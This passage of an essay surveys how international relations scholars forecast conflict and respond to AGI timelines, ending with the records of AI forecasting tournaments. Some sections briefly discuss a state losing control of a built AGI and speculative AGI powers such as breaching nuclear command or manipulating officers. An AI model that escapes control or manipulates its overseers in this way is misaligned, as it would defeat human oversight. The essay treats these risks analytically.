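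The study's stated limits are that the forecasters were volunteers, everyone used numbers (no group was assigned to use words instead), and the average forecast was for only 76 days ahead.

### Models that forecast conflict

Other researchers forecast with statistical models. These models use past cases to estimate which conditions tend to come before violence, then give every country a risk of violence for the coming months. The US government's main project of this kind in the 2010s was the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), and Ward ran one of the groups that built its models.

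His group built a separate model for each of several explanations of unrest, such as a weak economy, a very young population, the political system, or hostile exchanges between a government and its opponents. They then combined the models, giving more weight to those that had done better on cases held back from the analysis. The combination was generally more accurate than any single model. Ward suspects there may be no single best model, which is awkward for a discipline organised into rival schools.

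Precision and recall measure how well such a model does. For example, say that ten of 100 countries will have an insurgency next month, and a model warns of one in eight countries, six of which do have one. Its precision, the share of its warnings that prove right, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the insurgencies that it warned about, is 6/10, or 60%. It has also classified 94 countries correctly, but that figure is nearly useless, since a model that never warned of anything would get 90 right.

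Ward reports these results for ICEWS, from forecasts six months ahead for 167 countries:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgency | 89% | 80% |
| Rebellion | 84% | 88% |
| Domestic political crisis | 68% | 49% |
| Ethnic or religious violence | 98% | 71% |
| International crisis | 96% | 95% |

These figures are strong except for domestic crises, where the system missed half and about a third of its warnings were false alarms. But he had helped to build the system he was assessing, and his table doesn't compare it with a simple alternative.

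Simply predicting no change can score surprisingly well. Suppose that nine of the ten insurgencies in the example were already under way last month and the tenth is new. Someone who predicts that every country will stay as it was will warn about the nine, with 100% precision and 90% recall, but will miss the only new insurgency. Because insurgencies usually last for years, high scores can come mostly from predicting that current wars will probably continue for another six months.

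New wars are hard to forecast, even for a good model. If a model correctly identified 20 peaceful countries that each had a 5% risk of war in the coming year, we should expect one war and 19 false alarms, a precision of 5%. A government might still want the list, since the risk in those countries would be ten times the usual rate.

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo built the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. In its first prediction competition, which was open to outsiders, teams forecast how the monthly number of deaths from conflicts involving governments in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of the entries did better than the average entry, as combined forecasts had for ICEWS and the Good Judgment Project. A forecast of no change is hard to beat in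 such a contest, because most countries go from one month to the next without any such deaths. But war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, and a forecast of no change could not have given warning of it. In a second challenge, which opened in 2023, teams gave a range of probabilities instead of a single number, so their forecasts could include a small chance of a large war.

IARPA also paid for automated forecasts from public sources such as news reports. Ward lists successful forecasts, including riots in Paraguay in 2012 and the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013. Without the misses and false alarms, we can't calculate precision or recall, so these successes are weak evidence of accuracy. Charles Miller was more impressed by the Political Instability Task Force, whose models had predicted state failures with what he called "a good degree of accuracy", and thought the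 field might be close to a breakthrough.

### What the journals print now

People who forecast conflict now have places to publish. *Conflict Management and Peace Science* devoted an issue to forecasting in 2011, as did the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2017. The first issue of the International Studies Association's *Journal of Global Security Studies*, in 2016, included Ward's call for more predictions and less theory. The results of the first ViEWS competition appeared in 2022 in *International Interactions*, which had published Choucri's article in 1974. The study of rounding appeared in *International Studies Quarterly*, one of the field's leading journals, but it analyzed volunteers' forecasts that IARPA had already scored, so its reviewers did not have to decide whether to publish a claim about the future.

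The wider discipline seems to have changed less. Four years into IARPA's forecasting tournament, Nygård (2015) wrote in *Prediksjon i internasjonal politikk* ("Prediction in international politics") that scholars generally believed theories of international politics could explain events but not predict them. He disagreed, so he may have exaggerated how common the belief was.

The best figures on how often IR articles make testable predictions come from Andrew Miller's *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science* (2024). Miller started with 5,559 articles published in the top IR journals between 1992 and 2014, which Fomin and his colleagues had already classified. Of these, 817 contained a prediction, but only 27 predicted a specific event within a stated time. Miller read the 27 and, resolving unclear cases in the articles' favor, judged that 12, or about one in 460 of the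 full set, contained at least one prediction that could be proved wrong.

Miller could work out the outcomes of 23 predictions in the 12 articles, and 18 of them (78%) were correct. But scholars may have chosen easy cases, as Miller points out, and a yes-or-no count doesn't show whether a forecaster who always bet on the status quo would have done as well.

The count stops in 2014, before most of the tournament's results had appeared. It can serve as a baseline for measuring change, but no known study has made a later count to compare with it. We can say that forecasting has become a specialism with its own data, contests and special issues, and that before then almost nobody in the leading journals made a forecast that could be proved wrong.

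Many scholars were more willing to forecast outside the journals. Miller looked at the Twitter accounts of 82 political scientists who work on security or Europe and found 96 tweets, posted between 1 January and 23 February 2022, with some predictive content about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Nearly half were direct predictions. Peer review may discourage forecasts, since Twitter has no reviewers, but the tweets fit equally well with the idea that scholars like making forecasts that nobody will score, because a vague tweet is easy to forget or reinterpret.

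### Registering predictions

Scholars who run experiments often post their hypotheses on a public site before collecting data so that they can't adjust them later. Andrew Miller proposes that theorists do the same with predictions about the future. A theorist would list all the cases her theory covers, so that she can't pick the easy ones, and state what she expects in each, by when, and under which conditions. She would also say in advance how to score the results. The site would record any changes, and she could publish the article without waiting for the outcome.

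If a forecast's condition isn't met, the case doesn't count for or against the theory. Suppose a realist had registered in 1993 that Japan would build nuclear weapons by 2010 if American troops left. The troops stayed, so his prediction would have lapsed. He could fairly say that his condition was never met, because he would have written it down beforehand. But a cautious theorist could attach conditions that seldom hold, and then few of her forecasts would be scored.

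Miller accepts that a scholar may lose more from a wrong prediction than she gains from a right one. He replies that the same was true of testing explanations, and that those tests have become much stricter anyway. I am less hopeful because, in his paper, the events predicted in the 27 articles were due a median of eight years after publication, and one was due after 78 years. Someone who registers an experiment usually has her result within a year or two. A junior scholar who registers an eight-year forecast will probably face her tenure decision before she finds out whether she was right, so any credit she gets by then would be for registering it.

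He suggests that editors could encourage authors to register their predictions when an article claims predictive power, using the procedures many journals already have for experiments. No leading IR journal is known to require this, and there is no known count of scholars who have done so since he published the idea.

### Objections that remain

A forecasting question with a clear answer may not address what people care about. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed quietly. In December the South Korean coast guard caught a Chinese fisherman fishing illegally, and he killed one of its officers with a piece of broken glass. The question therefore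 resolved as yes, although its writer was presumably more concerned about clashes between navies.

The project's trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, where 2 is the worst possible score. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored the same. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31. With a base rate of 20%, these poor scores were due to bad luck at least as much as bad judgment.

The short time horizon is a more serious limit. Good scores over eleven weeks are some evidence of good judgment, but they don't show that anyone can forecast eight years ahead, as the typical dated prediction in Miller's sample required. Tournaments on AI have the same problem, since many of their questions take years to settle. A sceptic like Bernstein could accept every result from IARPA's tournament and still think forecasting the next great-power war is hopeless.

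Theorists' main objection is that a forecaster can be right without explaining anything. The superforecasters mostly treated each question separately and used whatever seemed helpful, without relying on a particular theory. The conflict models are less open to this objection, because each of Ward's component models is based on an argument from the literature and weighted by how well it forecast. Ward hoped that predictions would help scholars reject bad theories, but when a superforecaster is wrong about a coup, there is usually no theory to reject.

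## How have international relations scholars responded to AI timelines and takeoff arguments?

Few IR scholars have said when they expect AGI to arrive. Most of those who write about AI leave AGI out, and those who include it usually ask how it would affect war and the balance of power. A handful dismiss the idea. A scholar who refuses to discuss timelines is averse to forecasting if they think nobody can forecast technology, but not if they think AI companies are exaggerating.

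Many of the clearest statements come from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In autumn 2025 it published essays on AGI by IR scholars, and it commissioned a collection jointly with RAND, a think tank that does a lot of work for the US government. The scholars wrote for a university centre and a think tank, so their essays show what some scholars think about AGI but very little about what journal reviewers would accept.

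### Narrow AI, and a preprint that uses a timeline

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that IR scholars have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. This is their impression of the literature rather than a count. Typical subjects are autonomous weapons, the speed of decisions in a crisis, and whether better sensors could expose another country's nuclear forces. Scholars can study these subjects without any view on AGI.

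Scholars may also study narrow AI simply because they think it is urgent. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), Dafoe, a political scientist who had moved from Yale to Oxford to work on AI, said that the technology of the day could cause extreme harm even if people did no more than collect more data and build more sensors and computers. His examples were mass unemployment, a world economy run by a few firms, automated surveillance and repression, and the loss of submarines as a safe place for nuclear missiles.

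The preprint by Rendall and his colleagues rests on both a timeline and a claim about takeoff. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half also thought that once AI could do most tasks better than people, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The preprint describes three dangers of an American race to AGI: the United States might lose the race; fear of a shifting balance of power, and pressure to automate nuclear decisions, might start a war; and the winner might lose control of the AGI it had built. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races.

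The date gives readers a reason to care now, but the three dangers don't depend on 2047 in particular. This helps the argument, because the survey's answers vary a lot with the question. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) reports that AI researchers don't put the chance of automating all labour at 50% until the 2100s. This figure seems to come from the same survey, which asked about tasks in one question and whole occupations in another. An IR scholar could therefore take either of two dates from the survey, more than half a century apart.

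No known refereed IR article from 2025 or 2026 builds its argument on a dated forecast of AGI. The closest work by an IR scholar is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey Dafoe co-authored that appeared in an AI research journal in 2018.

### Scholars who ask what would follow

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) says that as a scholar of international security he is "not equipped to speak with confidence" about how likely AGI is in the near future. He therefore asks what AGI would change if somebody built it, and concludes that the first country to have it would gain less than people expect.

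Weisiger argues in part that enemies in war make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker chooses by flipping a coin in private, even a highly intelligent defender will guard the right road only half the time, the same as any other defender. An AGI could identify the best gamble available, but it could not be sure of the outcome. Weisiger's example is Germany's attack on France in 1940, which succeeded because the French and British were slow to see that the main force was coming through the Ardennes. If they had noticed sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army.

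The coin only keeps the choice from being predicted, and a defender with good enough sensors would still see the tanks moving. Weisiger responds that in Ukraine each advance in drones has led to new jammers and nets, and he expects the same to happen with AGI's weapons. He also thinks that nuclear weapons will go on protecting a state's vital interests, since they are easier to hide than to find. Finally, he argues that winning battles doesn't settle political conflicts, since the United States had enough firepower in Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed.

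James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his work on why states fight costly wars, makes a similar argument in the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, because it is by assumption something we can't yet conceive of. He considers the definition "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder. He compares the problem to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone says that an AGI could break into a country's nuclear command system, and someone else replies that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks, the first person can then say that the AGI would brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon says that if the rules allow any power that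 physics permits, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once.

He prefers to start with what a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't break the laws of physics, predict a coin flipped in private, or foresee exactly how a very complex process will turn out. The last limit matters most for a nuclear first strike, in which an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 separate steps must all go right:

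$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

The strike probably fails if each step works 99.9% of the time, but probably succeeds if each works 99.99% of the time. A planner would have to know the reliability of every step to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack. Fearon adds that there are no real test data for estimating the probability of such events, so it would be very hard to tell whether an AGI's forecasts were better than ours or badly misleading.

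This objection is to the forecasts an AGI would make about a war. Fearon takes no position on when AGI will come. He says his arguments do not depend critically on the date, although a short timeline could be more dangerous because governments might panic.

Fearon's main conclusion is that AGI wouldn't undermine nuclear deterrence. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and he doesn't think AGI would change that. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups to make biological weapons or spread distrust. He says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat. Rendall and his colleagues, who also disagree with him about nuclear strategy, think any analysis that leaves this out is "drastically incomplete". Fearon considers what a state could do with an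 AGI that obeys it, but they question whether it would.

### Does a conditional argument need a timeline?

Fearon and Weisiger can avoid saying when AGI will arrive, but they can less easily avoid saying how fast it would improve, because both rely on opponents having time to respond. Suppose a rival needs a year to find an answer to each new weapon. If a new weapon appears every two years, the rival is exposed half the time. If one appears every six months, the rival always faces about two that it hasn't answered. A hard takeoff would look like the second case or worse.

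Fearon's partial reply is that the leading state is slow too. It has to build factories, agree on designs and train troops, and an AGI with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm would still have to get it through "a thousand tiny policy decisions". These delays limit how quickly weapons appear, however fast AI advances. How much they limit it is an open question, and probably differs between drones, which need factories, and cyberattacks, which mostly don't.

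Assumed timelines shape the arguments more directly in the other chapters of the RAND collection. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She thinks the dangerous period is the one before it arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have progressed and may miscalculate, as the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly did between 1945 and 1962. A faster race might therefore be safer than a slow one, if it were reasonably open.

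Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and isn't an IR scholar, forecasts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because companies and countries cut corners on safety. The editors present his disagreement with Kreps as one about whether speed stabilises or destabilises, but it is also partly about dates. If Brundage is right, Kreps's dangerous period would last only about two years from publication, and shortening it would achieve little. If she is right about the date, waiting means decades of uncertainty. She assumes this timeline without arguing for it, although her conclusion is much less attractive without it.

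### Scholars who reject the forecast

Jon Lindsay studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He gives several reasons:

- AI firms, defence contractors and government offices gain money and influence by exaggerating what AI will do, whether they promise paradise or catastrophe.
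- Extrapolations such as *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, look precise but rest on dubious assumptions.
- Forecasters misunderstand intelligence and war. Computers "don't give a damn", as the philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979, and the judgement that guides a military decision depends on people who do.

Lindsay also accuses AGI's prophets of contradicting themselves, and says that anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, which describes AI as both a key determinant of world order and a destabilising force. That isn't much of a contradiction, since nuclear weapons have been both, and Kissinger and his co-authors say AI will destabilise "if unmanaged". Lindsay's other reasons are better, but they don't all bear on the forecast. A chief executive's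 financial interest in AGI is a reason to discount what he says about it, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Whether computers care about anything matters a great deal to whether they should command armies, but less to whether they will do most cognitive tasks as well as capable people.

Lindsay and the AI researchers differ partly because they use different definitions. Lindsay means a single system that exceeds people in all areas, while the survey question covered machines in general. A forecaster could give the survey's version a 50% chance by 2047 and still think Lindsay's version unlikely by 2041.

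Lindsay is one of the few IR scholars who have made a dated claim about AGI that others could score. If "approximately zero" means 1%, his Brier score for 2041 will be 0.0001 if AGI by his definition hasn't arrived and 0.98 if it has. He also warns that an AI crash may be near, and that the resulting financial crisis could harm global security more than an intelligence explosion would.

Michael Horowitz, who directs Perry World House and co-edited the RAND collection, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University published "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. According to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), which names the magazine as *Foreign Policy*, they want the United States to concentrate on practical uses of AI, as China has done by making steady progress and pushing to adopt the technology, especially in robotics. This recommendation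 also depends on a rough timeline, because spending the next two years spreading today's tools would be a much worse idea if AGI were two years off. Readers who accept it therefore have to accept that AGI is probably not close.

Schmidt has also moved in this direction. He and Selina Xu published a *New York Times* op-ed urging people to stop obsessing over AGI. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* connects the op-ed with growing doubts about America's technology strategy.

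Kannegieter isn't an IR scholar, but he wrote in *Lawfare*, which covers national security law and policy, and he is the only one of these critics to focus mainly on the technology. He was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had forecast AGI by 2027. Kannegieter thought that language models couldn't reason, would run short of good data and would keep making things up. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%, but that evidence is now out of date. ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in "Claude Opus 5", reported a score of 97.5% on the same version of the test.

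He also argues that leaders who believe the next few years will decide everything can justify almost anything, as American leaders did when they believed that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbours. On this view, a timeline can do damage even if the forecaster had good grounds for it. Dafoe had made a related point, that talking about an arms race can make one more likely. He drew this conclusion from the reaction to a remark by Vladimir Putin, who told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Putin was speaking offhand at a televised event about their science projects, and he also said that Russia would share its AI with other countries. The news agencies reported the first half, and security analysts around the world took it seriously.

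*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from outside IR, goes further and treats talk of an AGI race mainly as a way to justify huge investments, such as the $500 billion Stargate project, and to let companies shape the rules that govern them. It names RAND among the institutions that spread the comparison with nuclear weapons. But RAND also published Fearon's chapter, which argues that the comparison is mostly wrong. The RAND initiative published the chapter even though its donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who worry about AI.

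### Scholars who want the field to engage

Nathan Sears, who completed his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2022, argued that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and advanced AI had fundamentally changed international politics by making each state's survival depend on what other states did, a condition he called "survival interdependence". He thought treating these dangers as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposed "existential security" as an alternative. He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, the day after presenting his work at the International Studies Association's annual convention.

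Sears's *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, published in 2021 in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, shows that refereed IR journals would publish work on catastrophic risks from AI. Sears did not need a date for AGI because his argument was about how the possibility of human extinction affects relations between states.

In October 2026 a political scientist who had served on Sears's doctoral committee complained that almost nobody in the field was asking how a threat to all of humanity would affect world politics. He understood why colleagues doubted AI executives' claims, but thought that even a tiny chance of extinction deserved discussion. He also had doubts about the percentages that AI researchers attach to extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds, so the numbers reflect personal confidence and can look more precise than they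 are.

He doubted that theories of nuclear deterrence would help, because a state can be deterred by a threat to its cities and an AI system has no cities to threaten. He suggested drawing on the study of civil–military relations, which he thought fitted better. A government has to rely on an army strong enough to overthrow it, and some rulers protect themselves by promoting loyal officers over able ones, which makes the army less of a threat to them but worse at fighting. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they restrict what a system can do. Civilian control also has to be maintained constantly, and he expects the same of control over AI. The comparison does not depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

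Dafoe has been the most willing of the IR scholars to commit to a forecast. In a 2017 talk, when he was an assistant professor at Yale, he said superhuman AI in strategically important areas was likely to arrive in the next several decades. In the 2018 interview, based on a survey of AI researchers he had helped run, he gave about a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years and 30% within 25. He said nobody should treat the researchers as authorities, since they were experts at building AI and not necessarily at forecasting it, but he thought the probabilities were high enough to take seriously. He gave the talk at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and the interview was for a careers podcast linked to that movement.

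### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts the reasons these authors give for doubting AGI forecasts, setting them aside, or thinking them less important than other people do.

| Author | About forecasting | About technology and war | About commercial hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisiger | He can't judge how likely AGI is | Enemies adapt; nuclear weapons still deter | None |
| Fearon | Superintelligence has no usable definition | Complex attacks can't be tested; states can hide their weapons | None |
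| Kreps | People mean different things by AGI | None (she expects AGI to matter greatly) | None |
| Lindsay | Extrapolations give an illusion of precision | Machines lack judgement | Firms and officials profit from exaggeration |
| Kannegieter | Large errors sit behind confident headlines | Models can't reason; data will run short | Forecasters are raising money |
| Member of Sears's committee | There are no past cases to calculate from | None | Chief executives are not neutral witnesses |

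Every author in the table gives a reason about forecasting, but this only partly supports the common account. Fearon and Kreps complain about definitions, and a forecaster who wanted to be scored would agree with them. Weisiger is modest about his own knowledge of computer science, and declining to forecast outside one's field doesn't suggest an aversion to forecasting. Only Lindsay, Kannegieter and the member of Sears's committee object to the numbers themselves. Lindsay then offers a number of his own, and the committee member accepts percentages if everyone understands what they are.

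Weisiger, Fearon and Lindsay also devote far more space to technology and war than to forecasting, and they forecast freely when discussing those subjects. Weisiger expects preventive wars over AGI to be unlikely. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders over attackers on the battlefield. These claims are conditional and carry no probabilities, as is usual in the field, but they show that these scholars have not given up on predicting the future.

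The stated reasons do not include the surprise of 1989 or Tetlock's study of experts, though one of Fearon's footnotes cites a 1996 book on counterfactuals that Tetlock co-edited and Fearon contributed to. Weisiger and Lindsay do recall failed forecasts, but about cyberwar. Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society as people once feared, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to try. Lindsay says that officials exaggerated the danger of catastrophic cyberwar and neglected everyday espionage. Both draw their lesson from a false alarm, whereas most scholars failed to expect the end of the Cold War.

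### Explanations that don't involve forecasting

People who have considered why political scientists neglected AI mostly give reasons other than an aversion to forecasting. On *Academic Writing*, a page that lists his articles, the political scientist Henry Farrell introduces one from July 2025 by saying that political scientists have had "remarkably little to say" about AI, perhaps because its technical complexity puts them off.

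Almost all the political scientists Dafoe had spoken to by 2018 thought his project important. He saw the obstacle as methodological, since some branches of the discipline prefer statistics and experiments, and "it's hard to do experiments about the future". A reviewer with those preferences might well reject a paper on AGI, but she would also reject a philosophical essay about the past, so her objection would be to the lack of data rather than to forecasting itself.

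An older objection comes from scholars who study how societies shape technology. Dafoe began a doctorate in that field at Cornell, hoping to study AI, and found that the department emphasised how people construct science and technology. From that point of view, a timeline makes AGI sound as if it will arrive whatever anyone decides. Dafoe replied, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, that technology only creates options, but military and economic competition pushes everyone to take them. His master's thesis used the example of Japan, whose rulers kept most foreigners out until American warships arrived in the 1850s. IR constructivists also tend to emphasise social forces, so this objection may explain some of the field's coolness towards timelines. The objection did not arise from the failure to foresee the events of 1989, even if that failure helped constructivists to gain ground.

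Ridicule may also have discouraged IR scholars from engaging with AGI. According to *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, military strategists and foreign policy experts could until recently laugh at people who predicted AGI. But the article adds that a few years earlier hardly anybody took the danger seriously, even in Silicon Valley, so IR scholars who ignored AGI in 2015 were not unusual.

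### Testimony about rejected papers

If reviewers have been rejecting work on AI timelines, some authors should be complaining about it, but Dafoe doesn't in the 2018 interview. He advised students to present AI as a case of something the discipline already studied, such as the control of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and said that professors at Oxford and Yale were sympathetic if a student framed the topic well. He also said he had long planned to start working on AI after he got tenure, until a computer's victory at Go in 2016 convinced him not to wait. That suggests he saw a career risk, though he didn't say so, and his earlier research on war was itself a good reason to wait.

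The most detailed account comes from economics, where a professor who works on growth wrote a paper with a colleague about scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity. He reports that conference and seminar audiences liked the paper but that seven journals rejected it without review, including a journal on the study of the future that said it was out of scope. When a journal did send it to reviewers, one called the choice of probabilities "highly subjective" and said "it lacks empirical support". The professor protested that his main argument didn't depend on any particular probability. Another researcher replied that, after many rejections, he had got about ten papers on advanced AI through peer review.

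This is one author's account of his own rejections, and the paper may have had other faults. It is still the kind of evidence that a link between reviewers and AI forecasts would need, because a reviewer evidently did object to the numbers. It also counts against the idea that 1989 is to blame. The same objection turned up in a discipline whose theorists nobody had accused of failing to foresee the end of the Cold War, so a reviewer doesn't need that history to dislike subjective probabilities. (The author had his own theory, which is that the thought of extinction frightens editors.)

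There is no known testimony of an IR journal rejecting a paper because it contained an AI timeline, and no known reviewer report, editor's statement or submission record connects such a rejection to 1989 or to Tetlock. Some editors are willing to consider AI's near future when it concerns their own work. *Peer Review 2027* grew out of a meeting of editors from political science, sociology and communication journals, who wrote scenarios for how language models might overwhelm academic publishing.

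### What the journals accepted about cyberwar and China

IR journals have published plenty of speculation about other subjects. In 2012 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Rid defined war as violence for a political purpose, found that no cyberattack had met that definition, and thought it highly unlikely that one would. The journal published a reply by John Stone, *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, the next year. Also in 2013, *International Security* published an article by Lucas Kello on the dangers of the "cyber revolution" and another by Erik Gartzke that called cyberwar a myth. On China's rise, it published a 2005 article in which Aaron Friedberg asked whether conflict between China and the United States was inevitable, and a 2011 article in which Michael Beckley argued that America would keep its lead.

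Scholars writing about cyberwar and China had evidence that scholars of AGI lack. By 2012 there had been real cyberattacks, such as Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and there were decades of economic and military figures on China. These scholars also did not need to name a year. An article on AGI that resembled Rid's would define the term, examine existing systems, and say whether they were likely ever to meet the definition. Nothing in this record suggests that reviewers would reject it for being about the future. They might reject it for lacking cases, but IR journals have published theories of nuclear war for decades, even though nuclear powers have never used the weapons in a war against each other.

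Dated forecasts are another matter, and there the field's general habits explain most of what we see. By Andrew Miller's count, only about 0.49% of articles in leading IR journals made one. Suppose those journals had printed 100 articles on AGI, which is surely more than they have. At the usual rate, the chance that none of them would contain a dated prediction is

$$(1 - 0.0049)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

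Dated forecasts are rare in the journals on any subject, so we should expect AI timelines to be absent even if reviewers treated AGI like every other topic. Their absence doesn't show that reviewers are especially hard on AGI, or why dated forecasts are so rare in general.

### How to find out

Journals could use their own records to partly settle whether reviewers have kept AI timelines out of print. An editor could collect every submission on AGI since about 2016, note which ones included a timeline, and compare the decisions and reviewers' reasons with those for papers on cyberwar and China from the same years. If few submissions included timelines, reviewers could have done little more than discourage authors from including them in the first place.

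An experiment would separate the causes better, since the reasons reviewers write down may not be their real ones. Researchers could send each IR scholar one of four versions of a short manuscript, about either AGI or a Chinese military build-up, with either a dated probability or a conditional claim. If the dated versions did worse on both subjects, reviewers would be averse to forecasts. If both AGI versions did worse, they would be averse to the subject. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in favourable reviews from 40% to 25%, the study would need about 150 reviewers for each version, or 600 in total. The TRIP project has polled the field at that scale before.

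To test whether the result is connected to 1989 or to Tetlock, the researchers could ask reviewers to explain their decisions before anyone mentions either, and count how many bring one up. They could also compare scholars who were already working in 1989 with those who trained later. A difference between the two groups would not be conclusive, because older reviewers may doubt AGI for other reasons, but finding no difference would make it hard to argue that the memory of the Cold War's end still turns reviewers against AI timelines.

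## How well have forecasters done on AI itself?

The IR scholars who doubt AI timelines seldom mention how earlier forecasts about AI turned out. For a long time, few of those forecasts had come due. Some now have, and most of the forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### A tournament about catastrophe

The best-documented case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on the main threats to humanity and people with a record of accuracy over short periods. There were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, a title that dates from the Good Judgment Project.

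Everyone first forecast alone. The superforecasters and the experts then discussed their forecasts in separate teams. Next the institute merged teams from the two groups, and finally each merged team read another team's arguments. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute also rewarded people for writing arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

Few people changed their minds after months of this. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The two groups' estimates were much closer for nuclear war.

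The institute ran a follow-up study with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best they found would close the gap by about one percentage point on average. But the groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. This suggests that much of the disagreement was over how soon AI would become dangerous.

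### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
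| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which partly excuses them. The four results are closely related, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so we can't simply multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If we count the results as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by between two and four to one. That is some evidence for the experts, but far too little to show that superforecasters can't forecast AI.

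Experts on green technology made the opposite mistake. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only on AI. The AI experts may have done better partly because people tend to be optimistic about the technology they study.

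Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, much as the experts in Tetlock's first study had been. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views about 2100 to trust, but the participants who did best on the settled questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did worst.

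More results are due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Leaving the verdict to one named person avoids having to define AGI, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the progress of AI.

The institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly and could show whether their forecasts improve after surprises like these. Benchmark results are limited evidence about AGI, since a machine can exceed every forecast on a mathematics test without being close to outperforming a good lawyer.

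### Modellers who keep changing their dates

Some forecasters start from a measured trend and calculate when AI will reach a given level. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) depicted full automation of coding and then superintelligence, both in 2027. By January 2026, the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for full automation of coding was late 2029, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland was early 2032.

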